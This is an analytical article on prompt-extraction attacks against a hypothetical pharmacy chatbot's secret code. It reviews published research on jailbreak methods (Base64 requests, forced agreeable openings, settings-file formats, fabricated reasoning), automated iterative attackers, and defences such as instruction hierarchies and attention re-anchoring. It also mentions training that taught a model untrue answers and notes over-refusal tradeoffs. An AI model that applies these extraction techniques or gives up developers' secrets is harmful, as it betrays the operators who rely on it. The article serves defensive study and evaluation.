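| GPT-3.5-turbo | 87.0% | 34.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 63.0% | 13.0% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 89.1% | 65.2% |
| Mistral Small | 75.9% | 24.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 83.3% | 56.7% |
| Granite 4.0 | 58.8% | 29.4% |

Rewording the instruction helped on every model, and on Gemini-2.5-flash it removed most of the problem. But on GPT-4.1-mini and LLaMA-3-8B, the most effective attack format still worked on more than 60 per cent of the prompts. On LLaMA-3-8B, three of the cipher-like formats became slightly more effective after the rewording.

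The original instruction in the published example already said that the model must not reveal the key "in any form", a phrase researchers have also tried against hostile web pages. So at least in this case, a broader prohibition doesn't fully explain the improvement. Longer policies can also increase how much a model gives away without stating the secret.

The reworded prompts were tested with the same requests as the originals, so the second column shows the success rate of an attacker who didn't notice that the instructions had changed. A persistent attacker would probably do better. But the table overstates how often the secret itself came out, because revealing a fragment of the instructions was enough to count as a leak.

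The numbers for the last three models need some caution because they fit sets of 29, 30 and 34 prompts, not 46. Fewer prompts may have passed the direct test on those models, in which case fewer than 46 held on all seven.

The paper also gives rates for groups of formats, and these show what an attacker gains by trying several. On LLaMA-3-8B, the most effective format resembling a log or settings file worked on 82.6 per cent of the original prompts, while the rate for the whole group was 97.8 per cent. A group's rate can exceed that of its best member only if it counts every prompt that leaked in at least one format. (The rates for the last three models in the table are simple averages, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.)

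### Repeated attempts

Even very good wording may leave a small chance of failure, and an attacker can try many times. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, the chance of at least one leak in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a success rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance of a leak in 1,000 attempts is 63 per cent. If the pharmacy doesn't limit how many messages a visitor can send, a simple program could make that many attempts in a day.

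That figure can change greatly if the attempts are not independent. At one extreme, an attacker sends the same request every time to a model whose settings make it always give the same reply. Repeating the request adds nothing, so the chance of a leak stays at 0.1 per cent. In less extreme cases, some assistants are easier to attack than others. Suppose half of all assistants never leak and the other half leak in 0.2 per cent of attempts. The average leak rate is still 0.1 per cent, but an attacker who picks an assistant at random and makes 1,000 independent attempts on it has a 43 per cent chance of success, because half the time he will pick one that never leaks.

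For an attacker who learns from each refusal, on the other hand, a rate measured on his early attempts will be too low.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested this kind of attacker. They put three secrets, including an authentication token and a database ID, in a system prompt and had a second model try to obtain them. The second model made ten attempts per round. After each round, it used the best attempts so far and information about how the target had responded to write the next ten. The researchers stopped when a reply scored at least 0.9 out of 1, which normally meant it contained all three secrets.

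| Protection in the prompt | Round in which it failed | Attempts by the end of that round |
|---|---|---|
| Rules against revealing credentials | 49 | 490 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 | 840 |
| Labels giving the system prompt priority | 247 | 2,470 |
| Security rules at the start and end | 277 | 2,770 |

With no protection, the model revealed the whole prompt almost at once, so the wording did delay the attacker. Placing rules at both ends of the prompt delayed the attacker for more than five times as many rounds as the plain rules did. However, each figure appears to come from a single run, so the exact ranking may be partly due to luck.

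The scores stayed near zero for most of each run, then jumped to 0.9 or more within one round once the attacker had found an approach that worked. None of these four protections had failed completely after 25 rounds, so a developer who stopped testing then would have had little warning. The constant p in the formula describes this pattern poorly.

These results come from one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its built-in safety filters turned off, so a normal deployment might resist longer. Nearly all the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for testing AI systems, and the paper recommends these tools.

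Deep and colleagues conclude that every defence that relied on the model eventually broke, but one of their own results complicates this. When they combined the four protections in the table with a screen that checked incoming messages for attacks, 23 of 5,000 attempts leaked something. The highest score was 0.1, and a single secret was worth 0.3, so no secrets leaked. The leaks could only have been the assistant's name or fragments of its instructions, which would matter little to the pharmacy if the discount code stayed hidden.

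The screen, which is separate from the wording, may explain part of this result. Also, no number of failed attempts can show that the chance of success is zero. If the attempts had been independent, 5,000 without a leaked secret would still be compatible with a success rate of up to 0.06 per cent per attempt, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, another 1,000 attempts would have a 45 per cent chance of obtaining a secret.

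## Why can a user's request override the instruction?

The model receives a confidentiality instruction and a request to break it in the same sequence of tokens, and nothing in the surrounding software gives the instruction priority over the request. Database programmers have faced a similar problem since the late 1990s, when attackers began entering commands into web forms, and they found a reliable remedy.

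### The comparison with SQL injection

Databases take commands in a language called SQL. Suppose the pharmacy's website has a box for a phone number, and its program pastes whatever the visitor types into an SQL command that looks up orders. In an attack called SQL injection, a visitor could type punctuation that ends the phone number early, then add a command of his own. The database would run that command too, and might return every customer's orders.

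The remedy is the parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the phone number separately. The database interprets the command before it fills in the blank, so it treats the visitor's text as a phone number to search for, even if that text looks like a command.

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's adviser on computer security, warned developers not to expect the remedy for SQL injection to work for language models. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explains that a database handles commands and data differently, while a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. The model does not settle its instructions before it reads the rest of the text, so developers cannot reserve a blank for data. They can mark the untrusted text or train the model to favour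 instructions over data, but he thinks such methods try to add a distinction that the technology lacks. He sees a good chance that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that has privileges and can be tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. The pharmacy's assistant fits this description because it can read the discount code and the customer can't.

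The comparison understates how hard extraction is to prevent. In David C's main example, a job applicant hides a command in a CV. Perfectly separating instructions from data would solve that problem, because a CV should only be data. But the company wants the assistant to do what the pharmacy's customers ask, so a customer's request to repeat the system prompt would still count as an instruction. To refuse it, the system would also need to know which instructions that customer is permitted to give. Parameterised queries don't determine users' permissions in a database either.

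Yang and colleagues ran DataSentinel, a program that detects injected instructions, on 600 extraction requests, and it flagged only 38.3 per cent of them. Many of the requests just asked the assistant to read out earlier text, and were not meant to divert it from its task.

Companies train models to rank a developer's instructions above a user's, but this ranking is a learned tendency that nothing enforces. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, offer evidence of how it can fail. They built probes that measure, from a model's internal state, which source the model associates with a piece of text. Style mattered more than the marker attached to the text, so the model represented text that imitated a trusted source much like text that came from that source. When the researchers inserted fabricated reasoning in the style of the model's own, attacks on leading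 models succeeded 60 per cent of the time. Without it, they almost never succeeded. The degree of confusion also predicted whether an attack would succeed before the model had produced any output.

The 60 per cent is a general attack success rate, so it doesn't measure how likely the pharmacy's assistant is to reveal the code. Imitation also can't explain every extraction. Requests to print the prompt as a settings file sound like they come from an ordinary user, yet they worked well in the tests by Sahu and colleagues.

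### Gaps in what models learn to refuse

An older explanation starts from how companies train models. A model first learns to predict text, then to follow instructions, and then to refuse certain requests. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two ways the last stage can fail and tested them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3.

The first reason is competing objectives, where a request sets the model's other training against its training to refuse. For example, an attacker can ask the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. Following a harmless instruction like this is normally good behaviour, and a refusal would be an unlikely continuation of such an opening, so the model tends to answer. On a set of 32 harmful requests, this worked on GPT-4 for seven (22 per cent). A neutral greeting in place of the agreeable phrase worked for only two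 (6 per cent), which suggests that the content of the opening mattered, though both counts are small. Similarly, forbidding the usual words of refusal worked on 25 per cent of the requests, while reversing those rules worked on none.

The second is mismatched generalisation. Models learn to read and write many kinds of text that rarely or never appear in refusal training. Wei and colleagues wrote harmful requests in Base64, which encodes data as letters and digits, and asked for replies in the same form. GPT-4 complied in 34 per cent of cases, and the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo in only 3 per cent, mostly because it couldn't understand the request.

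*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* concludes that making models larger would not close the gaps in refusal training or remove its conflict with other training goals. New abilities let attackers make new kinds of request, which refusal training must also cover. The training method behind GPT-4's predecessors also penalised a model for moving too far from its original text predictions, which built in some conflict with refusal. Training against particular attacks helped only with those attacks. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play request, but for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the 28 attacks succeeded.

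These experiments concerned harmful requests, and secrets in a prompt may be harder to protect. Advice on committing a crime is harmful in any conversation, so a company can train a model to refuse it using thousands of examples. The six-digit code is secret only because of a sentence in the pharmacy's prompt, so the model has had no training in withholding that particular code. It has to rely on a general tendency to obey developers, which conflicts with an equally general tendency to help users. The assistant also needs the code for its work, so it can't treat the whole subject as forbidden.

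*Why Are My Prompts Leaked?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared plain requests for a prompt with requests that concealed their purpose, without including a confidentiality instruction. Plain requests produced a complete match for 2 per cent of prompts on Llama-2 (7B) and 1 per cent on Mistral (7B), while disguised requests did so for 37 and 19 per cent. Mismatched generalisation would produce this gap in a model that has learned to refuse only plain requests.

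The results for GPT-4 are less clear. On the March 2023 version, disguised requests did worse than plain ones by the same measure (65 per cent compared with 79), but slightly better when the researchers looked for any 12 consecutive tokens of the prompt (7 per cent compared with 3). These results are hard to reconcile, because a complete copy of any but the shortest prompt would contain 12 consecutive tokens from it. The first measure probably gave some short or loosely matching replies a full score. Liang and colleagues suspect that older OpenAI models had not learned to keep prompts secret. If so, disguising a request would do little to help an attacker.

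Wei and colleagues could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, because they could not see inside the commercial models. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two ideas "a prominent hypothesis" and said the reasons for such failures were not sufficiently understood.

### Familiar prompts

Liang and colleagues also asked whether some prompts leak more easily than others. They suspected that a model more readily repeats text that seems familiar to it, and measured familiarity by perplexity:

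perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln P(token i | earlier tokens))

Here N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 40 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it had been choosing among 40 equally likely ones. A lower perplexity means the text is more familiar to the model.

Across 748 test cases, prompts with lower perplexity, meaning those more familiar to the model, generally leaked more. This pattern appeared in Llama-2 (7B), but in the much smaller Phi-1.5B most prompts leaked little even when they were familiar.

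The researchers then reworded the prompts. Lowering the average perplexity from about 38 to 24 raised complete extraction on Llama-2 from 37 to 67 per cent, as they expected. But another rewording raised the perplexity to 52, and extraction still rose, to 59 per cent. They suggested that these prompts were familiar after all because a language model had written them. That explanation undermines the experiment, since perplexity was supposed to measure familiarity. Something else about machine-written prompts may make them easier to extract.

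A model can also reveal keys and codes, even though random strings are unfamiliar text. Liang and colleagues found that long technical descriptions of software functions, full of web addresses and generated keys, were more likely to be extracted in full than ordinary-language prompts of similar length. In the successful extractions they examined, a few of the model's attention heads appeared to copy the prompt token by token, which doesn't require the text to be predictable.

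### Following the attention

In 2026, Yang and colleagues looked inside models for the reason a confidentiality instruction loses its influence. Their account concerns attention, the calculation by which a transformer, the kind of network behind these assistants, combines information from different tokens. Each layer of the network contains several attention heads, and each head works as follows:

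1. Every token in the context has a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the token in its setting. The head turns this into a key, which it uses for matching, and a value, which holds the information to pass on.
2. At the position where the next token will appear, the head computes a query.
3. It compares the query with each key to get a score called a logit: logit = (query · key) / √d, where d is the length of the key. The logit is high when the two lists point in similar directions.
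4. A function called softmax turns the logits into positive weights that add up to 1. Each weight is e^logit divided by the sum of e^logit over all tokens. The head then adds up the values in proportion to these weights.

Each attention head calculates weights the same way for every token. It reserves no share of the weight for the developer's instruction, and any weight it gives to the user's request is unavailable to that instruction.

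The researchers tested Llama-2 (7B), Llama-3.1 (8B) and Mistral (7B), using ten system prompts, 100 confidentiality instructions and 200 extraction requests. Combining all of these gave 200,000 cases per model. They counted an attack as successful if the model explicitly revealed the prompt, and as failed if it clearly refused. For each case they calculated the Defense Attention Ratio:

DAR = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

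A_def is the average attention weight that the reply's tokens gave to each token of the instruction, and A_adv is the same for the request. A ratio of 0.5 means the two received equal attention per token. If the request's tokens received three times as much, the ratio would be 0.25.

Successful attacks tended to have lower ratios than failed ones on all three models, but the size of the difference varied. The researchers call this imbalance attention drift, although it was already present when the model produced the first token of its reply.

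They then compared the two groups of tokens at each step of the calculation. The hidden states were about equal in magnitude, and the request's keys had only a slight advantage. A clear separation first appeared in the logits, and softmax widened it. The difference may already have existed in the hidden states, though, because comparing magnitudes doesn't reveal differences in direction, and direction largely determines the logits.

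### How large is the advantage?

Yang and colleagues published figures for logits of zero or more, on the grounds that softmax gives negative logits negligible weight. In successful attacks on Mistral, 8.705 per cent of the request's tokens had such logits, with a mean of 0.616. For the instruction's tokens, the share was 5.839 per cent and the mean was 0.523. If the request and the instruction are equally long and negative logits count for nothing, the request's share of attention relative to the instruction's is roughly

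(8.705 / 5.839) × e^(0.616 − 0.523) = 1.49 × 1.10 ≈ 1.64

The advantage comes mostly from the number of tokens with a non-negative logit and less from how high those logits are. The same calculation gives about 1.2 for each of the two Llama models.

But tokens with negative logits still get some weight. A token with a logit of −1 gets about a fifth of the weight of one with a logit of 0.616, and more than 90 per cent of the tokens in both groups have negative logits. The next table shows how the result for Mistral changes if every negative logit has the same assumed value.

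| Assumed value of negative logits | Request's attention relative to the instruction's | Share of the request's attention from negative logits |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.12 | 68% |
| −3 | 1.42 | 22% |
| −5 | 1.60 | 4% |
| Ignored | 1.64 | 0% |

Ignoring negative logits is therefore harmless if they are around −5 but badly wrong if they are around −1. Yang and colleagues' formal condition for ignoring them assumes that every negative logit lies below some threshold. For the error bound in their derivation to stay within 10 per cent on Mistral, that threshold would have to be about −4.6. They don't report an average for the negative logits, but some probably fall between −4.6 and zero, since the positive ones average only about 0.6. If each group's logits followed a normal distribution that matched the published figures, the ratio would be about 1.3, and at least half the attention in each group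 would come from negative logits.

An advantage of 1.3 to 1.6 per token is modest and doesn't by itself explain how an instruction could lose nearly all its influence. The advantage may be much larger in particular attention heads or attacks than it is on average. Length also matters, because with the same advantage per token, a request four times as long as the instruction would receive between five and seven times as much attention in total.

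### Does the attention cause the leak?

Low ratios are correlated with successful attacks, but they could be an effect of the model complying rather than the cause. The researchers mainly measured attention in the last layer, after earlier layers have largely determined the next token. A model that is about to refuse may attend to the confidentiality instruction because that text is also about refusing.

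The order of the text could also contribute. The request always came after the instruction, so it was closer to the reply, which might favour its tokens whatever their content. This could explain the gap in the logits, since the published figures cover only successful attacks. It doesn't explain why the ratio differed between successful and failed attacks, because the order was the same in both.

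A better test is to change the attention and see whether leakage changes. Yang and colleagues did something close to this with a defence called AREA (Attention Re-Anchoring). It inserts a soft prompt, a short series of trainable number lists that stand where tokens would normally go but don't correspond to words, between the confidentiality instruction and the user's message. The default length is eight positions. The model itself stays unchanged, and the training adjusts only the soft prompt, with three aims:

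- On ordinary questions, the first token of the reply should give more attention to the instruction than to the question. The penalty is roughly −ln(A_def / A_user), where A_user is the average attention to the user's tokens.
- On extraction requests, the model should produce a fixed refusal sentence that appears in the instruction. The researchers used 20 requests that Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito had published.
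- On ordinary questions, the replies should stay close to those the model would give with no defence.

A second language model scored how much of the prompt each reply revealed and how useful the assistant's ordinary replies were, both on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Model | Leakage, instruction only | Leakage, AREA | Usefulness, instruction only | Usefulness, AREA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7B) | 4.73 | 1.57 | 7.29 | 6.53 |
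| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 6.14 | 1.40 | 7.64 | 7.13 |
| Mistral (7B) | 5.76 | 2.06 | 6.64 | 6.27 |

Since 1 is the lowest possible score, AREA removed most of the measured leakage, and it reduced usefulness only slightly. Two other defences, which replace the written system prompt with learned numbers, usually leaked slightly less but made ordinary replies much worse.

The soft prompt was also trained to produce refusals, so this doesn't show that restoring attention was responsible. To separate the two effects, the researchers removed one part of the training at a time on Llama-3.1. Leakage rose in both cases, slightly more without the refusal training than without the attention training. A random soft prompt gave almost no protection. Without the attention training, the model sometimes refused at first and then complied later in the same reply.

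So the attention training reduced leakage beyond what refusal training achieved alone. It used only ordinary questions, so it is unlikely to have just taught the model to recognise attacks. Giving the attention training more weight reduced leakage further. This is evidence that attention plays a causal role in leakage, but the soft prompt could have changed more than attention. A cleaner test would alter only the attention weights while the model writes its reply.

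Earlier results also give reason for caution about judging an explanation by how well the defences based on it work. Liang and colleagues used their account of attention to design defences, including a decoy prompt for attackers to extract and a long meaningless string placed before the real prompt. In their tests on Llama-2, complete extraction fell from 37 per cent to 9 per cent with the decoy and 6 per cent with the string. When Yang and colleagues tried the same two defences on Llama-2 with a newer collection of attacks, the leakage scores were 5.51 and 5.66, both higher, and therefore worse, than the 4.73 for a confidentiality instruction alone.

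The three models in the attention study are small and date from 2023 and 2024. Repeating the measurement on a commercial model would require access to its internals. AREA also reduced leakage on four other open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. This result makes the defence more credible, but it doesn't show that attention drift caused the leaks on those models, because the soft prompt again included refusal training.

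Yang and colleagues also tested AREA against attackers who knew how it worked. Requests designed to compete with the instruction for attention, or to distract from it with a long harmless opening, scored below 1.3 on Llama-3.1, compared with about 7 without a defence. Another attacker used a language model to revise its requests over up to 100 rounds of five requests each. When this attacker could see only the assistant's replies, leakage rose slightly but stayed well below the level without a defence.

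The researchers then used the true prompt to pick out the most successful of the same requests. After 90 rounds, the average similarity in meaning between the replies and the prompt was about 0.67, close to the 0.68 in the main test with the confidentiality instruction alone. Most of these replies paraphrased the prompt rather than copying it. Giving less weight to usefulness in training restored some of the protection.

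Yang and colleagues describe this selection as an upper bound, because a real attacker doesn't have the true prompt to compare with. That is reasonable for a long set of instructions but too optimistic for the pharmacy's discount code, because an attacker who collects several possible codes can try each one at the checkout.

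## Do newer models keep secrets more reliably?

OpenAI trains its models to follow a developer's instructions even when a user tries to override them. The results are the best reason to think that a confidentiality instruction could become dependable.

### Teaching a model to rank instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) traced both extraction and prompt injection to models giving text from strangers the same priority as the developer's instructions. Their remedy, the instruction hierarchy, trains models to rank developer instructions above user requests, and both above text returned by tools. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. For example, the pharmacy's assistant should reply in Spanish if a customer asks, because nothing in the company's prompt forbids it, but should refuse to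 give him the discount code.

The OpenAI researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of examples. For compatible instructions, they split requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and put these at different levels of the ranking. The model learned to give the reply that the whole request would have produced. For conflicting instructions, they had a language model write attacks, and GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to answer as if it had not seen the attack, or to refuse if it had no other way to proceed.

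The examples about system prompts taught the model to refuse requests for the prompt's text but still answer harmless questions, such as whether it could browse the web. Some of the answers in these examples were untrue. In one, a user asks about the start of the conversation, and the model learns to reply that the user's own message came first.

Wallace and colleagues left attacks aimed at passwords and other private data out of the hierarchy training, to see whether the model would protect that data anyway. It did so better than a similar model without the training. This is the paper's most important result for the pharmacy, because OpenAI can't train a model on a code that the pharmacy hasn't created yet.

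Results on tests of unfamiliar attacks improved by up to 34 per cent, but those tests also covered jailbreaks and hostile text from tools. The paper also reports a 63 per cent improvement against system prompt extraction. This figure is less relevant to the code because the test counted a leak only if the reply contained more than half the words in a prompt. A reply that gave away just a password would not have counted.

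The researchers also compared training with prompt instructions by giving the comparison model a system prompt that explained the ranking and told it not to reveal passwords or keys. Training worked much better than these instructions, and in some tests the two together worked best. However, the trained model refused more harmless questions about its prompt, and the researchers expected powerful attacks to still succeed.

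### Adding an attacker to the training

OpenAI has since added a level to the ranking. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, gives every instruction an authority level, and OpenAI sets some rules that neither developers nor users can override. OpenAI now uses "system" for its own instructions and "developer" for those of a company like the pharmacy, so the pharmacy's system prompt ranks below OpenAI's rules and above the customer's messages.

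Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the ranking as a rule about sets of replies. B_0 is the set of all possible replies, and C_i is the set that the instructions at level i would allow. Starting from the highest level:

B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i, if at least one reply is in both sets

B_i = B_(i−1), otherwise

Suppose the pharmacy's prompt forbids any reply that contains the code, and a customer asks for the code. No reply can both follow the prompt and tell him what it is, so the model should ignore his request.

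Suppose a user asks for the code's digits in reverse order. If the company's instruction forbids only giving the code itself, the reversed digits comply with both the instruction and the request, so under the rule the model should provide them. The ranking of instructions decides which one prevails in a conflict, but the model still has to recognise the conflict. The ranking also applies to messages rather than people, so a branch manager and a stranger have the same authority when they type into the same chat.

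To train GPT-5-Mini on this rule, Guo and colleagues wrote tasks with three parts: a higher-ranked instruction, a gap for an attack, and a short program that checks the reply. A second model, which has no safety guardrails, fills the gap with an attack, tests it on the latest version of GPT-5-Mini, and revises it based on the result, up to a fixed number of tries. The researchers then reward GPT-5-Mini for replies that pass the check. As GPT-5-Mini improves, the attacks become harder because the second model is always testing them against a stronger version.

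The researchers used programs as judges because a model in training can learn to fool a language-model judge. This limits what the training can reward directly, since a program can detect a PIN in a reply far more easily than a paraphrased customer record. The training is therefore more like protecting the pharmacy's code than protecting its records.

A model could also earn rewards by refusing every request that mentions a password. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues included tasks in which the password is not confidential, according to the prompt, and counted refusals on those tasks as failures. When they left these tasks out, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1 to 95.7 per cent, but the score for answering permitted requests fell from 95.0 to 83.1 per cent. At the pharmacy, such a model might turn away employees who use the code legitimately. A high secrecy score is therefore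 hard to interpret without a helpfulness score.

The next table shows how often the original and retrained models obeyed the developer's instruction on three fixed sets of attacks by users.

| Test | What the attacker wants | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | A password | 98% | 100% |
| Tutor Jailbreak | The answer to a maths problem | 97% | 99% |
| Tensor Trust | A password or a forbidden phrase | 76% | 91% |

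The attacks in Gandalf and Tensor Trust come from online games. Tensor Trust players try to steal a password or make the model grant them access, and the figures here may combine both kinds of attack. In Tutor Jailbreak, a reply that gave hints but not the answer counted as a pass, so this test would miss secrets that leak without being stated. Such leaks can be a greater problem in more capable models.

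GPT-5-Mini scored 98 per cent on Gandalf before the new training, but in Jawad and Brunel's tests the same model paraphrased its system prompt in 28 per cent of cases despite a plain instruction. The tests used different attacks and different kinds of secret. A model can protect a password by avoiding a single word, but almost any description of what the assistant does can end up paraphrasing a long prompt. This may also be why Zheng and colleagues found planted keys impractical to extract.

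### What people could still extract

Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and let them revise their attempts. Those who succeeded against a given model on a given type of task shared a bounty, usually $510. Against GPT-5-Mini, they succeeded in 36.2 per cent of tasks, averaging 33 attempts per task. Against the retrained model, they succeeded in 11.7 per cent, despite averaging 52 attempts. When a second copy of the retrained model checked each reply, their success rate fell to 7.1 per cent.

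This is a large improvement under realistic conditions, and good evidence that the training did more than teach the model to recognise old attacks. The retrained model failed in only 0.4 per cent of attempts, so a developer could truthfully have reported a pass rate of 99.6 per cent for a model that people broke in more than a tenth of tasks. (If the attempts had been independent, that rate would have led to success in about 19 per cent of tasks, so the successes were probably concentrated in the easier ones.)

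Even 11.7 per cent may be too low for a company with a secret, which needs to know whether anyone succeeded rather than what share of people did. The 265 tasks appear to be pairings of one person with one of 19 types of instruction, or about 14 people per type. About 31 pairings succeeded. Those successes could all have involved two or three weak types, or they could have been spread so widely that every type failed at least once. Judging by their names, only about six of the 19 types concern secrets, and the others include rules about emoji and file formats.

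The researchers also froze the retrained model and trained a version of GPT-5, with its safety guardrails removed, to attack it. The attacker's success rate was low at first but rose gradually during training. The checking model slowed this rise but didn't stop it.

They also found that some familiar advice about prompts stopped working. Repeating the developer's instruction after the user's message made GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly reduced its ability. Similar additions helped the retrained model little and reduced its ability more, and some made it less robust. A developer who moves to a newer model should therefore test again whether protective wording helps.

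### OpenAI's results for its commercial models

Newer models have not always done better. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes one test in which a user tries to extract a secret from the system prompt and another in which the user tries to make the model say a protected phrase. OpenAI noted that gpt-5-main, the faster of the two main GPT-5 models, had regressed on the company's instruction hierarchy tests, and promised a fix.

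OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the company's later use of a much stronger attacker, a model trained only to find weaknesses in other models. The attacker earned rewards for successful attacks, while a group of defending models earned rewards for resisting them and completing their tasks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In tests that attacked the older GPT-5.1 through outside content, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios and human attackers in 13 per cent. A model that can withstand GPT-Red has therefore resisted a more capable attacker than most of the pharmacy's customers would be.

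The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Sol, including those reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), and for its successor, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Direct attacks come from the user, and indirect attacks come from content the model reads.

| Model | Date of result | Test | Attempts counted | Attacks that succeeded |
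|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Direct, by GPT-Red | Single | 0.05% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Direct, automated | Single | 0.01% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | Indirect, automated | Single | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Indirect, automated | Single | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | Indirect, by Gray Swan | 15 per scenario | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Indirect, by Gray Swan | 15 per scenario | 8.5% |

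The newer model does better in every comparison in the table. The rows from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, show the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts works.

However, none of these figures measures how often a model leaks secrets. The direct attacks are attempts to override developer instructions of any kind, and the card's section on robustness has no separate figure for secrets. The indirect attacks measure whether hostile text can redirect the model, and stealing data is only one aim of such attacks. A model could become much harder to redirect and still describe its system prompt to a customer who asks politely.

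The 0.05 per cent figure also comes from tests against the same attacker that supplied the training examples, although OpenAI used scenarios it had held back. Such results call for caution because resistance to one generation of GPT-Red did not carry over to the next. OpenAI had used earlier versions to train every production model since GPT-5.3, and each release resisted attacks better than the last, but the finished GPT-Red could still break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI ran these tests itself and that independent testers still need to check whether the results hold elsewhere.

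An average can also hide a type of attack that succeeds much more often. In one class of direct attack, the attacker presents the model with fabricated reasoning, much as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell did in their experiments. OpenAI reports that such attacks succeeded up to 95 per cent of the time or more on GPT-5.1 and less than 10 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol. If the true rate on Sol is close to 10 per cent, it is far above the average of 0.05, and an informed attacker would use this method first.

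Astra's card also covers leaks with no attacker. OpenAI gave its models deliberately difficult office tasks, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The bad outcomes it counted included unintended disclosures of data, which occurred in 14.1 per cent of cases with Sol and 4.3 per cent with Astra. When OpenAI added its standard policy on when to ask the user for approval, Sol's rate fell to 8.8 per cent but Astra's stayed about the same, at 4.5 per cent. As with GPT-5-Mini, written instructions seem to have made less difference once training had removed most of the failures.

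### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (October 2025) argued that researchers had been testing defences against attackers who were too weak. The group, which included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried to break twelve published defences, each with an attack suited to it. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

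Their automated attacks all work in a loop that proposes a text, scores the result and uses the score to improve the next proposal. One version trains a language model to write better attacks. Another keeps a population of attacks and has a language model produce variations on the best. A third uses the target's internal calculations to estimate which changes to the text would help. The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 human attackers. They assumed that an attacker had a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much computing it would take.

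Two of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks some of the text with special delimiters and tells the model how to treat it, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Against a fixed set of attacks, success rates were as low as 1 per cent, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both defences. People in the competition produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. Another defence, RPO, uses an automated search to find protective wording, like Jawad and Brunel's method, but it protects against harmful requests. Attacks on it succeeded 98 per cent of the time.

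Defences that retrain the model did no better. Meta SecAlign trains a model to ignore instructions in outside content. Its developers had reported that a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded 96 per cent of the time. StruQ, which has a similar purpose, failed in every case tested, usually because the attack imitated a system prompt. Circuit Breakers, a defence against harmful requests, also failed every time.

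The result seriously undermines the original claims, but it is weaker evidence about secrets in a prompt. The tests measured harmful answers and redirected tasks, and none of the results above shows how often an attack extracts a password from a system prompt. Some of the attacks used information that the pharmacy's customers would not have, such as the model's internal calculations. A success rate of 95 per cent doesn't show how many attempts each success took, so it isn't comparable with the per-attempt rates for Astra.

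Nasr and colleagues also point out that, in image recognition, training against a fixed collection of attacks failed when attackers adapted. Training helped only when researchers kept generating new attacks as it went on, and then only against the kinds of attack they generated. *IH-Challenge*, which Nasr also co-wrote, and the work on GPT-Red both generate attacks in this way. So *The Attacker Moves Second* doesn't refute them, and its argument suggests that they should do better than the defences it broke. But when Guo and colleagues trained a fresh attacker against their finished model, the attacker's success rate rose here too, which suggests that the newer training makes attacks harder without ruling them out.

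Developers' fixed test sets can show that a known weakness has returned, but their attacks soon become familiar, and a perfect score reveals little about new attacks. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's card for the August versions of the models, reports a perfect score for Sol on known attacks delivered through connected services. Automated attacks through outside content had succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time against the July version. This comparison is rough because both the versions and the attacks differ. OpenAI also dropped the connected-services test from Astra's card because recent models were scoring at or near the maximum.

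### What a 99 per cent pass rate means with many users

Suppose a model passes 99 per cent of a developer's extraction tests, and 1,000 people a month each make one attempt to get the pharmacy's code. The result depends on how the remaining 1 per cent is distributed:

- If every attempt has the same 1 per cent chance of success, about ten people a month will get the code.
- If 1 per cent of attacks always work and the rest never do, the code may stay secret until someone posts a working attack online. After that, anyone can get it.
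- If 1 per cent of system prompts are vulnerable to everything and the rest to nothing, the pharmacy will probably never have a leak. But if its prompt is one of the vulnerable ones, all 1,000 people will succeed.

A developer can partly distinguish these cases by testing its own prompt and repeating each attack many times, but not from the published pass rate alone.

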